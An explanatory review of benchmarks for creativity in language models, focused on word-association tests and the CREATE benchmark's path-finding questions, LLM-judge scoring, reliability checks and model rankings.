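A model can get better at the DAT without getting better at the Alternative Uses Test, a closely related test of divergent thinking. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, 2026) raised models' DAT scores by up to 14 percentile points on the human scale by adjusting their parameters directly, and these models also improved on the Alternative Uses Test. Activation steering, which alters the signals inside a model while it runs, raised DAT scores by about as much, but the gain didn't carry over to the Alternative Uses Test. Developers who train or tune models to raise the DAT score therefore can't assume that anything else will improve.

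No test significantly predicts output diversity, not even the DAT, which researchers use to measure divergent thinking. The DAT scores each list of words separately, so a model can give nearly the same list every time without lowering its score. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, puts "quasar" in 39 of 40 answers. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that current models can be good at connecting distant concepts within one answer but poor at varying their answers, a pattern they call "jagged creativity".

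The evidence on output diversity is thin, though. In the first version of their paper, Schapiro and colleagues named the Conditional DAT as the best predictor, mainly because it correlated with NoveltyBench at 0.63. Only about ten models had all the necessary scores, too few for that correlation to be statistically significant. The latest version drops the claim. But failing to find a predictor with so little data doesn't show that none exists.

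### Scientific ideation

The same caution applies to scientific ideas, where none of the four tests keeps a significant correlation once general ability is removed. The data can't show whether word tests have no connection to thinking of research ideas or a moderate one.

Only 20 to 22 models had scores on LiveIdeaBench, so the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.56. If a word test's true correlation with idea quality were 0.3, the study would find a significant result only about one time in four. At 0.2, which is about how well the Alternative Uses Test predicts people's creative achievement, it would do so about one time in seven. A word test that worked as well for models as the usual tests do for people would therefore usually show no significant correlation here. PACE's plain correlation with the idea scores in the first version was 0.32, and with 21 models the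 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.66.

The idea scores are also uncertain, because LLM judges assign them. If the scores are noisy, every correlation with them shrinks. If only half of the variation in the scores reflected real differences between the models' ideas, even a perfect measure of idea quality would correlate with the scores at only about 0.71, the square root of a half. The models' average scores are close together, from 6.06 for Llama 3.3 70B to 7.18 for DeepSeek-R1, so a little noise could change their order.

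*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compares four automatic measures of creative text, including one that looks for phrases reused from the web and one that measures how unexpected each word is to a language model. The measures agree little with one another, and each behaves differently across kinds of writing. Measures of sentence structure do badly on research ideas because people often express new ideas in formulaic language. A word test might therefore predict one measure of creative work but not another, and it would be hard to say which result to believe.

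The models with idea scores in the first version were also from early 2025 or before, so the comparison can't show whether word tests would help distinguish the much stronger models of late 2026.

### The test that disappeared

In the first version, Schapiro and colleagues reported that their new test, the Divergent Remote Association Test (DRAT), did predict scientific ideation. The test gives a model four unrelated anchor words, such as "heartbeat", "oscillator", "pipeline" and "topology", and asks for ten nouns that are as different as possible from each other, each of which could apply metaphorically to all four anchors. A noun counts only if it is closer to at least one anchor than 90 percent of random nouns are. The nouns that count are scored as on the DAT, and an answer with fewer than three of them gets zero.

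An answer that began with "river", "symphony" and "skeleton" scored 82. A list of similar words, including "rhythm", "pulse" and "flow", scored 71. A list including "sunrise", "thunderbolt" and "maze" scored zero, because none of its words was close enough to an anchor.

The DRAT correlated significantly with LiveIdeaBench, at 0.57, and at about 0.5 after controlling for general ability. The DAT and the Remote Associates Test together explained only about 1 percent of the variation in idea scores, and adding the DRAT raised that to 29 percent. This seemed to show that a test of scientific thinking needs to require associations that are both distant and relevant, as finding the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease did.

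But the result depended on how the test was set up. With fewer than four scientific anchors, the correlation fell to 0.18 for two and 0.41 for three. With four everyday anchors, drawn from a general database of concepts, it was 0.24. Under the DRAT's instructions, words must fit all four anchors, but the scoring requires them to be close to only one. When Schapiro and colleagues scored each word by its least similar anchor, which is closer to the instructions, the correlation was 0.32 and not significant.

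With 21 models, the correlation between two unrelated measures can easily reach 0.3 by chance, so trying several designs and keeping the best one tends to overstate how well a test works. The chosen design's correlation of 0.57 was also barely above the smallest the study could reliably detect. Schapiro and colleagues showed that small changes to the minimum number of surviving words made little difference, but a convincing check would need models that were not used to choose the design.

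The DRAT also seems to have measured mainly relevance. A model scores zero if it fails the relevance threshold, while naming similar words lowers its score only slightly, as the three lists show. Passing answers score 70 or 80, so GPT-5.4's average of 52 suggests that it passed on around seven anchor sets in ten, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's average of 10 suggests about one in eight. This fits the DRAT's correlations with the two halves of the Conditional DAT, which were 0.64 for closeness to the cue and −0.38 for novelty. Of the five qualities that LiveIdeaBench's judges score, the DRAT best predicted clarity (0.71). It didn't significantly predict feasibility, and its link to originality wasn't significant after controlling for general ability.

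The latest version leaves out the DRAT, so the study no longer includes any test that predicts scientific ideation. People who cite the first version for that claim are relying on a result the paper has dropped.

### One creative ability or several

Schapiro and colleagues conclude that no single word test predicts every kind of creative work, but models may still have a general creative ability. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran 83 models on 67 text datasets from earlier research and averaged the results into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, STEM, stories, figurative language and humor. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain many scores. A single factor explained 81.5 percent of the variation between models across the six domains.

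Much of the difference may come from averaging. Each domain score in AGC-Bench usually combines many datasets, so errors in individual datasets tend to cancel out and the domains look more alike. A word test is one short task, and Schapiro and colleagues compare it with one benchmark at a time. Also, none of the six domains is specifically about output diversity, where the word tests did worst. In CreativityPrism, an earlier collection with only nine tasks and 17 models, scores agreed more within a domain than between domains.

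The common factor correlates with general knowledge and reasoning, which raises the same doubt as the Remote Associates Test does. Beaty, Deshpande and their coauthors report that it can still be separated from both. They also found that telling a model to "be creative" raised its scores far more than turning on its reasoning mode, and they take this as evidence that the benchmark measures creativity specifically. This is suggestive, but the instruction might also lead models to write in a style that scorers associate with creativity, without improving their ideas.

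Word tests can be weak predictors even if creative ability has a general factor. Models that write better stories may also tend to make better jokes and solve more puzzles, while their ability to list ten unrelated nouns predicts only a little of this. In the AGC-Bench results, creative ability was significantly more general in models than in people on the five tasks that both took. A single test score might therefore be more informative about a model than about a person, if someone finds the right test.

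## How the CREATE benchmark is built and scored

The word tests have opposite faults. A list of random nouns does well on the DAT because nothing has to connect the words, while in the Remote Associates Test the item's writer made every connection in advance. CREATE, a benchmark that Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) published in March and revised in May, tries to avoid both. A model has to connect two real things in as many ways as it can, and LLM judges assess whether each connection is true and how special it is. (Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *CREATE*, use the same name for an unrelated set of 155 picture puzzles modeled on the Remote Associates Test.)

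One sample question is about links between the actor Dakota Johnson and people who have starred in fantasy or science-fiction films. A good answer is that Johnson is the stepdaughter of Antonio Banderas, who voiced Puss in Boots in the *Shrek* films. The model has to write each answer as a path, which is a chain of triples that links the two ends of the question. A triple is one fact in the form thing, relation, thing, such as "Dakota Johnson, stepdaughter of, Antonio Banderas". The model has no database or search engine, so it has to find the path among the facts it learned in training.

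### How the questions are made

Wadhwa and colleagues built the questions from Wikidata. One of them came about as follows:

1. They chose a small class of things that share a relation, in this case people who were members of Scuderia Toro Rosso, a former Formula One team.
2. They paired two members of the class, the drivers Sebastian Vettel and Max Verstappen.
3. They picked one of the pair at random, Verstappen, and added another fact about him, that his partner is Kelly Piquet.
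4. They kept only the two ends of this chain and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, turn them into a question about how Vettel is connected to a partner of Kelly Piquet.

CREATE excludes questions in which the starting person already meets the end condition. It also leaves out relations such as gender, native language and date of birth, which put huge numbers of people in one class.

The chain from Vettel through Toro Rosso and Verstappen to Piquet is called the source path. It shows that the question has at least one good answer, but a model doesn't have to reproduce it. A model could instead go through Red Bull Racing, since Vettel and Verstappen both drove for that team, or through the short list of Formula One world champions, and the judges would score either path on its merits.

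There are 931 questions, built from 11 relations.

| Subject | Relations used to form the small classes | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lives and careers | Award received (99), member of a sports team (99), position held (94), member of an organization (89), child (88) | 469 |
| Films | Cast member (96), producer (65), screenwriter (60), director (47) | 268 |
| Medicine and genetics | Medical condition treated (100), genetic association (94) | 194 |

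One medical question is about ways to connect prednisolone, an anti-inflammatory drug, with a substance that blocks the action of folic acid. The source path goes through ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease that doctors treat with both prednisolone and methotrexate, a folic acid blocker.

Under the standard instructions, the model should give as many distinct paths as possible, prefer exclusive relationships such as parent or founder, and include little-known "trivia" as well as famous connections. For a celebrity, it should look beyond the person's main profession. Every path must start with the named thing, end with the stated condition, and pass only through concrete, real-world entities.

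### Scoring a single path

A path must first be connected, with each triple starting where the previous one ended. Wadhwa and colleagues give an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, tries to connect the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar to a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The path goes from Abdul-Jabbar to some unnamed books, then to "academic scholars" who reviewed them, and then jumps to the scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. No triple links the reviewers to Gates, so the path doesn't count.

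gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, then judges whether each triple is true. It is instructed to accept a plausible relationship even if it can't verify it, but a single false triple reduces the quality of the whole path to zero. This makes long paths risky. If a model being tested gets each triple right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, about 73 percent of its three-triple paths will be entirely true, compared with 59 percent of its five-triple paths.

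The benchmark also scores how specific each connection is. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that Johnson is more strongly connected to Banderas than to her other fellow actors, because she has had far fewer stepfathers than co-stars. They measure specificity by the number of things that could take the same place in a triple. For "Vettel, member of, Toro Rosso", the judge estimates how many people could replace Vettel and how many teams could replace Toro Rosso. About 14 drivers raced for Toro Rosso in Formula One, and Vettel drove for fewer teams than that, so the larger of these two classes has about 14 members.

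The score depends on the larger class. Otherwise, "Dakota Johnson, citizen of, United States" would look like a special connection because she has few citizenships, even though more than 300 million people are US citizens. The judge's estimate becomes a score from 1 to 5.

| Size of the larger class | Score | Example of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 5 | Being Antonio Banderas's stepchild |
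| 11 to 99 | 4 | Having raced for Toro Rosso |
| 100 to 499 | 3 | Having won the Nobel Prize in Literature |
| 500 to 4,999 | 2 | Having served in the US Senate |
| 5,000 or more | 1 | Being a US citizen |

A path's specificity is the score of its weakest triple:

quality of a path = lowest score among its triples if all of them are true, and 0 otherwise.

In the path from Vettel to Piquet, the relationship between Verstappen and Piquet scores 5 and the links through Toro Rosso score 4, so the path has a quality of 4.

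This rule limits the path quality possible on some questions, because the question fixes the last triple of every path. Another sample question asks for connections between the actor Robbie Vinton and someone who is a painter. Every answer has to end with "somebody, occupation, painter", and there are far more than 5,000 painters. However striking the rest of the path is, its quality can't be more than 1 unless the judge badly underestimates the number of painters. The score then depends only on how many different true paths the model finds. A question that ends with Kelly Piquet's partner has no such limit, so it can produce much higher scores and larger gaps between models. Questions with narrow endings therefore have more influence on a model's average.

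### Discounting repetition

Without a penalty for repetition, a model could produce a long list by varying a single idea. GPT-5 gave 19 paths for the question about Abdul-Jabbar and the American Academy. Thirteen began with his studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, and most of these then named a different professor there. The other six began with his Presidential Medal of Freedom and named other recipients.

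To detect such repetition, Wadhwa and colleagues turn the text of each path into an embedding and calculate the semantic distance x between every pair of paths. They then rescale it:

d = ½ × (1 − cos(π × (x/0.7)²)) for x up to 0.7, and d = 1 for anything larger.

The cosine here only produces a smooth curve that rises slowly from 0, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off at 1. A distance of 0.2 becomes 0.02, 0.4 becomes 0.24 and 0.5 becomes 0.52. Wadhwa and colleagues chose the curve after looking at examples. They saw no value in having two paths less than 0.4 apart, because these were nearly always variations on one connection. Paths more than 0.7 apart were substantially different, and any further distance mostly reflected whether they shared a few words.

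Rescaling greatly lowers the scores of long, repetitive lists. Suppose a model gives 50 true paths of quality 5, all at a distance of 0.2 from one another. With the patience setting of 0.9 explained below, the list would score about 14 without rescaling and 5.7 with it, only slightly more than the 5 points one path would get alone.

The embedding compares wording, though, which doesn't always reflect the connections a path makes. Two example paths in the paper connect the director Christopher Nolan with the screenwriter Lisa Joy. In one, Nolan's brother Jonathan is married to her. In the other, Nolan directed the *Dark Knight* films, which Jonathan co-wrote, and Jonathan is married to her. Both depend on Jonathan's marriage to Joy, but their rescaled distance is 0.77, so the second path counts as mostly new.

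The opposite happens with two paths from Josefa Edralin Marcos, the mother of the Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos, to a lawyer. One goes through a relative who was a lawyer himself, and the other through her son to a lawyer he is said to have mentored. The paths end with different people, but their rescaled distance is only 0.24. A measure that used the people and relations in the paths, as well as the wording, might be fairer.

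### Creative utility

CREATE combines quality and distance into one score for the whole set of paths, called creative utility. The formula is adapted from NoveltyBench. With the paths placed in order,

creative utility = sum over all paths of pⁱ⁻¹ × (quality of path i) × (distance from path i to the nearest earlier path).

Here i is a path's place in the order, and the distance is the rescaled one. The first path has nothing before it, so its distance counts as 1. The patience p describes how far down a list a user is willing to read. At a patience of 0.7, the tenth path has a weight of only 0.04, and the first five paths carry 83 percent of the total weight of an endless list. At 0.9, the tenth path has a weight of 0.39, and the first five carry 41 percent. Wadhwa and colleagues prefer values close to 1 because they think someone looking for ideas would be willing to read a list of moderate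 length. Unlike NoveltyBench, CREATE doesn't divide by a term that grows with the length of the list, which would have penalized models for giving more answers.

For example, three true paths, X, Y and Z, might have qualities of 5, 4 and 3. The semantic distance is 0.40 between X and Y, 0.58 between X and Z, and 0.80 between Y and Z. Rescaling turns these distances into 0.24, 0.78 and 1.

The score depends on the order of the paths. The scoring program sets that order one path at a time, always adding the path with the highest product of quality and distance from the paths already chosen.

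- X comes first because it has the highest quality, and it adds 5.
- Z comes next, because 3 × 0.78 is about 2.33 while Y offers only 4 × 0.24, or 0.96. Patience reduces its contribution to 0.9 × 2.33 = 2.10.
- Y comes last. Its nearest neighbor is X, so it adds 0.81 × 0.96 = 0.78.

The total is 7.88. Y is a better path than Z but adds much less because it largely repeats X.

If X is false, its quality is zero. Y then comes first and adds 4, and Z adds 0.9 × 3 × 1 = 2.7, for a total of 6.7. The score drops by only 1.18 points, even though X was the best path, because Y is no longer discounted for resembling X.

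The formula takes the highest total over all possible orders, but the program chooses one path at a time and doesn't always find the best order. Suppose X has a quality of 5 and Y and Z each have a quality of 4. X is at a distance of 0.40 from each of them, and they are 0.80 apart. The program starts with X, which makes both Y and Z look repetitive, and the total is 6.65. Starting with Y and Z and adding X last would give 8.58. Y and Z by themselves would score 7.6, so a model can lose points by adding a true path that is better than either. This probably has little effect on averages over 931 questions, but a program could avoid the problem for short lists by trying every order.

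Utility can also exceed the number of paths, because quality keeps its scale from 1 to 5 in the calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues interpret a score of 18 as meaning at least 18 paths, which would be correct if each path could add at most 1. Their own results show that a path can add more than 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averages a utility of 5.30 from only 2.84 true paths per question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 13.41 at a patience of 0.9, where the weights of even an endless list add up to only 10. Four paths of quality 5 are enough to reach 18 at a patience of 1, and five are enough at 0.9, where the highest possible score is 50.

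Scores also depend on the judge. Wadhwa and colleagues' public code uses a patience of 0.9 and rejects any path with a false triple, as described above, but its default judge is GPT-4.1 mini. To compare a new model with the published results, users have to switch the judge to gpt-oss-120b.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

CREATE's main advantage is that its answers can be checked against facts. A judge can settle whether Banderas was Johnson's stepfather without the taste it would need to grade a short story. The search is also large enough to be difficult. If everything in the graph had 30 facts attached to it, 27,000 chains of three facts and 810,000 chains of four would lead away from any starting point, and most would never reach the required end. A model can't pass by naming unrelated things, and it can't easily memorize the answers because there is no fixed list of them.

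Wadhwa and colleagues call the grading "objective", which is a little too strong. The facts and class sizes are objective, but the scores depend on a language model's judgments about them. Sorting the class sizes into five wide bands helps, because confusing 150 with 400 doesn't change the score, but an error that crosses a band boundary, such as confusing 90 with 110, still does.

Another objection is that the questions resemble trivia. Nearly four fifths are about people's lives and careers or about films, and the instructions explicitly ask for trivia. Wadhwa and colleagues consider this a strength because an expert would find the connections interesting. But a model that knows more facts about actors will find more paths between them, even if it is no better at making associations. *CresOWLve* (2026), the collection of creative puzzles mentioned earlier, separates factual from creative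 questions so that researchers can compare performance on the two, but CREATE does not. Researchers could check whether a model lacked knowledge or failed to make associations by asking it separately about each fact in the good paths it missed. If it knew all the facts, it failed to associate them. The questions are also only in English, so the scores may not carry over to other languages.

Biomedical researchers who search for paths use a softer rule than CREATE's weakest-link rule. *Heterogeneous Network Edge Prediction*, which predicts which genes are involved in which diseases, uses a measure called the degree-weighted path count. It takes the same two class sizes for every link as CREATE does, but raises each to the power −0.4 and multiplies all the results together, so every link affects the score. Suppose one path has a link that 5 things share and a link that 6,000 things share, while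 a second path has two links that 400 things each share. If the smaller class always has one member, CREATE gives the first path a 1 and the second a 3. The biomedical measure ranks the first path higher, at 0.016 versus 0.008.

Neither ranking is right for every purpose. A generic link often spoils a connection. For example, "they both live in the United States" adds nothing to any path. But the biomedical researchers chose the power of −0.4 based on how well it predicted known links between genes and diseases, whereas CREATE's rule starts from an intuition about what makes a connection strong.

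CREATE also measures less of associative creativity than its description suggests, because neither remoteness nor surprise affects the score. The two ends of a question are always fairly close, since the source path needs only a small shared class and one further fact to join them. A connection can be specific without being surprising. Many film fans know that Banderas was Johnson's stepfather, but the connection still scores 5 because few people can have that relationship.

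Creative utility ignores originality too, since it compares a path only with the others in the same answer. In one question, models must connect the French director Jean-Pierre Jeunet with a nominee for the European Film Award for best animated feature. Only one model went through Jeunet's film *Micmacs* to one of its actors, Yolande Moreau, who had a voice role in the nominated film *Mia and the Migoo*. Its path has a quality of 4, and it would have received the same credit if every other model had given it. Wadhwa and colleagues measure how far a path is from those of other models, but report this separately.

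### Does the task resemble hypothesis generation?

Wadhwa and colleagues claim that CREATE shares the demands of real creative work such as generating hypotheses, particularly the very large search space. On the project's website, they describe it as a test of "the same associative processes" that writers and scientists use, which is a stronger claim and harder to defend.

The two tasks do have the same structure. *FIG-MAC* (2026), a system in which several models work together to produce hypotheses, traces automated hypothesis search back to Swanson's pattern of linking A to C through B, and a short CREATE path follows that pattern. Scientists also search for such paths in practice. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights* describes a program that proposes important paths between any two entries in Hetionet, a biomedical network with more than two million links. A user might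 ask how the gene *GJA1* could be involved in insomnia. The program looks for types of path that are more common than chance would predict and ranks individual paths by how specific they are, which is close to what CREATE rewards. CREATE's 194 questions about drugs and genes come close to this kind of scientific work.

But CREATE requires only paths that could explain a hypothesis, not the hypothesis itself. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) separates the two. In the search for new uses of existing drugs, the hypothesis is one new triple, "drug, treats, disease", and the paths through known facts explain why it might be true. In CREATE's format, the fish oil case would be "fish oil, lowers, blood viscosity" followed by "blood viscosity, raised in, Raynaud's disease". Both statements were already in print, so a judge could accept the path, but a model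 would get no credit for Swanson's further step of concluding that fish oil might help patients. CREATE's instructions might even rule out the path, since they forbid abstract concepts and blood viscosity is a property, not a concrete thing.

A CREATE question also gives both ends of the connection, or at least a description of the far one, whereas researchers often have only a disease or a puzzling result and have to decide what to connect it with. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) covers part of this gap. It gives a model an early research question and a large collection of papers, and the model has to find the earlier work that would inspire the project, which may not be the work on the most similar topic. Scoring is based on what lead authors say influenced their own papers.

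A researcher also has to choose among the paths. In the biomedical network, *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* examined 1,206 types of path between drugs and diseases, and used 755 known treatments to find which types are more common when the drug works. This gave a reason to trust some paths more than others as evidence for a new treatment. Most CREATE questions offer no comparable way to rank paths, because the paths aren't evidence for anything. A path from Vettel to Piquet's partner is an example. The score therefore can't show whether a model would recognize the one connection worth testing, which was the hard part in the computer ranking of links to Raynaud's disease.

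Comparing hypotheses with later research is a harsher test than checking known facts. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) counts a generated hypothesis as inspiring if later publications contain an experimental design, a measurement or a gap in the evidence that bears on testing it. In an automated evaluation, 74 of 1,176 hypothesis versions (6.3 percent) met this standard. The figure depends partly on how well the search finds relevant papers, but it shows how much selection is still needed after a system produces plausible candidates.

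The direct way to test the claim would be to check whether models with high CREATE scores also produce better research ideas after controlling for general ability, as Schapiro and colleagues did for the word tests. In their results, scores on Kombine, a similar benchmark that also uses Wikidata, follow general ability much more closely than LiveIdeaBench's scores for research ideas do. If connecting facts and proposing research drew on the same ability, the gap would probably be smaller. But noise in the idea scores could also produce this gap, so it is only weak evidence against the claim.

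## How CREATE was checked and how models score on it

CREATE's scores depend on the accuracy of an LLM judge. Wadhwa and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's in three small studies, then tested whether other judges would produce the same scores.

### Checks against people

Two annotators rated the specificity of 75 paths, and their ratings agreed with each other at 0.68. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, correlated with their average rating at 0.67, so it did about as well as a second person would. GPT-5-mini did much better, at 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues kept gpt-oss-120b partly for its cost, and it was the best of four candidates at telling true triples from false ones. GPT-4.1 mini, the default judge in the public code, was the worst of the four at both tasks.

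To test how well the judge separates true triples from false ones, annotators looked up 346 triples on the web and found 274 true and 72 false. The judge rejected 94 percent of the false triples but accepted only 77 percent of the true ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 85.9 percent.

The last comparison was between creative utility and people's overall sense of creativity. For 105 questions, annotators looked at all the paths in an answer and rated the set from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated with creative utility at 0.55, so the two share about 30 percent of their variation. Some of that agreement is built in, because annotators were told that almost no two paths in a highly creative set share a central concept, and utility also rewards paths that differ. Annotators were also told to favor well-known intermediate steps and treat obscure ones as a weakness,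 while the models were asked for little-known trivia as well. This difference may have lowered the correlation.

To see how much the choice of judge matters, Wadhwa and colleagues had three different judges score six model setups' answers to 165 questions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.76 for creative utility and 0.31 when the judges rated each answer's creativity from 1 to 5. All three judges put the six setups in the same order on creative utility.

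Breaking creativity down into class sizes and facts clearly makes the scores more consistent. But part of the agreement doesn't come from the judges, since the number of paths and the distances between them are the same whichever judge is used. Krippendorff recommended drawing only tentative conclusions from agreement values between 0.667 and 0.8. The raw scores also vary a lot between judges. GPT-5-mini at low effort scores 9.94 with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and 6.81 with gpt-oss-120b, a bigger difference than the gap between many of the models. Judges can also agree because they miss the same things.

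### True facts that the judge rejects

The judge's main weakness is obscure facts. The percentages from the truth check imply that it rejected about 63 of the 274 true triples and 68 of the 72 false ones. So nearly half of its rejections were wrong, compared with about 2 percent of its acceptances.

The judge rejected a triple linking the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann on the grounds that there was no verifiable record of a musician called Rick McPhail, who in fact plays in the German band Tocotronic. In another path, it rejected a triple naming a doctoral student of the computer scientist Edmund Clarke, and another placing Clarke at Harvard, where he taught before moving to Carnegie Mellon. The judge's instructions tell it not to reject a fact just because only trivia enthusiasts would know it, but that doesn't help when the judge itself lacks the knowledge.

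Because a single rejected triple reduces a path's score to zero, these errors compound along the path. If the judge accepts each true triple with probability 0.77 and its errors are independent, a path of three true triples gets credit about 46 percent of the time (0.77³), and a path of four about 35 percent of the time.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic for the leading models. The judge's errors tend to cluster, since a judge that has no information about McPhail will reject every triple about him, and clustered errors affect fewer paths than scattered ones. The error rate also differs between models. The judge accepts 86 percent of all GPT-5's triples, so it can't be rejecting more than about 14 percent of the true ones. At that rate, at least 64 percent of GPT-5's true three-step paths should be accepted.

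Even so, these errors are especially harmful in a test of associative creativity, because the facts that connect remotely associated things are often ones that few texts mention. A model can lose credit for a path because the judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrongly rejects an obscure fact in it. This could hide differences among the best models, which probably produce the most facts of this kind. A fix that takes little work would be to look up only the rejected triples on the web, which would have meant checking 131 of the 346 triples in the annotated sample.

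### Which models score highest

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 score highest, with no significant difference between them. The table gives averages per question at a patience of 0.9. The third column shows what the score would be if false paths kept their full quality.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Paths judged true | Utility ignoring truth | Creative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
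| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 22.6 | 18.0 | level with Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high) | 11.5 | 19.3 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 21.2 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 17.8 | 15.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (medium) | 5.9 | 18.7 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (extra high) | 6.4 | 15.1 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 5.8 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 5.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

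Sonnet 4.6 scores about as well as GPT-5.5 with half as many true paths because its paths differ more from one another and are slightly more specific. The truth check changes the ranking considerably. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro would come second and gpt-oss-120b would beat GPT-5. The check cuts gpt-oss-120b's score by almost half and GPT-5's by less than a quarter. The judge is also gpt-oss-120b, but these results show no obvious bias toward its own answers.

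Scores vary widely between questions. Sonnet 4.6 averages 13.4 with a standard deviation of 9.7, partly because some questions limit how good any path can be. The averages are still fairly precise because there are 931 questions. Wadhwa and colleagues compared six leading models in pairs at a patience of 1, and 13 of the 15 differences were significant. The exceptions were between the two models tied for first place and between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.7 at extra high effort.

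Some scores are surprisingly low. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores lower than the model it replaced. Opus 4.7 is newer and generally more capable than Sonnet 4.6 but scores several points lower. At high effort, it also scores below GPT-4.1 (9.4), an April 2025 model that doesn't reason before it answers.

### Creativity or willingness to answer

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the low scorers hold back or think too briefly. Brief thinking may explain the score of Opus 4.7, which sets its own reasoning length. At high effort, it used about 2,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, while Sonnet 4.6 used 12,100. At extra high effort, Opus 4.7 used twice as many tokens as at high effort and gained 1.3 points. But brief thinking can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer model used more tokens, 3,200 against 1,800.

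Holding back is a better explanation there. CREATE gives a false path zero points but doesn't deduct any, so a model scores best by including every path that has any chance of being true. Exams without negative marking encourage students to guess in the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, criticizes most benchmarks because they "reward guessing over abstention".

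Artificial Analysis' own test, *AA-Omniscience*, gives an independent measure of how readily models guess. It has 6,000 factual questions, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it didn't get right. A model that always guesses will have a rate near 100 percent, while one that declines to answer when unsure will have a low rate. When GPT-5.5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its rate at 86 percent, against 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also answered the most questions correctly, at 57 percent.

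The two Gemini models are easier to compare because their factual knowledge is about equal. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 56 percent of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55 percent. But Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 percent, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly, and it scores 1.7 points lower on CREATE. For most users, declining such questions is an improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests ran the models at different settings.

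Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same pattern less clearly. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured its hallucination rate at 28 percent, less than a third of GPT-5's, and on CREATE it gives only 2.8 true paths per question. On the Abdul-Jabbar question, much of its reasoning was about whether it could verify that each person was a member of the Academy. But Haiku is also a small model and probably learned fewer connections in training.

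Willingness to guess can't fully explain the scores, though. Gemini 3 Pro guesses as readily as GPT-5.5 but ranks in the middle of the table. Opus 4.7 is more cautious than GPT-5.5, but the judge accepts the same share of both models' paths, 56 percent, even though GPT-5.5's are longer and have more places to go wrong.

If CREATE gave one point for each accepted path and subtracted one for each rejected path, GPT-5 would lead with about 7 points per question, followed by GPT-5.5 with 5, Sonnet 4.6 with under 3, and Opus 4.7 with about 1. Gemini 3 Pro would fall below zero. This penalty would change the ranking, but the cautious models still wouldn't be on top. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, might be wrongly rejecting some of Opus 4.7's paths, which are the most specific of these models' and may rely more often on facts the judge doesn't know.

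CREATE therefore seems to measure how many good connections a model will produce when mistakes carry no penalty. That is reasonable for brainstorming, where a person can discard the bad ideas, but less useful to a scientist who has to spend months testing each one. An experimenter could separate ability from caution by telling every model explicitly that false paths won't lower its score. The current instructions call for both quantity and facts, which a cautious model could interpret as favoring either one.

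### More reasoning and different prompts

More reasoning helps GPT-5-mini. From low to high effort, its utility rises from 7.0 to 10.2 and it finds three times as many true paths, though it uses twelve times as many tokens. For gpt-oss-120b, utility is 9.1 at low effort, 9.0 at medium and 9.1 at high. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that thinking models aren't always more effective on the task, even with large token budgets.

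The token counts weaken that conclusion. At high effort gpt-oss-120b used only 5 percent more tokens than at low effort, so the setting barely changed how much it reasoned. For two other open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3.1 Think, doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens had almost no effect, but Qwen used about 3,200 tokens and Olmo about 10,300 under either limit. These experiments show that the models stop early, but not whether longer reasoning would help. GPT-4.1 is better evidence that scores depend on more than reasoning. It scores 9.4 with about 1,100 tokens and no reasoning stage, while GPT-5-mini at medium effort scores 8.5 with 6,400.

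Wadhwa and colleagues also tried four ways to get more creative answers from the same model. One tells the model to be creative in the type of relationships it explores. Verbalized sampling makes the model attach a probability to each path. The iterative method shows the model its first answer and requires different paths. Resampling asks the original question several times independently and pools the answers. The table shows the resulting creative utility.

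| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini (medium) | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 9.4 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| "Be creative" | 9.9 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| Verbalized sampling | 6.3 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Iterative | 13.8 | 14.2 | 9.8 |
| Resampling | 16.0 | – | – |

Telling models to be creative barely changes their CREATE scores, although the same kind of instruction raised scores on AGC-Bench more than switching on reasoning did. This may be because CREATE checks facts, so a model doesn't score higher by sounding more imaginative. In a sample answer to the Abdul-Jabbar question, GPT-5-mini gave 20 paths when told to be creative, but nine of them run through something unnamed, such as "literary festival" or "public radio program". Verbalized sampling lowers scores because models give fewer paths. Wadhwa and colleagues suspect that assigning the probabilities makes the task more complex.

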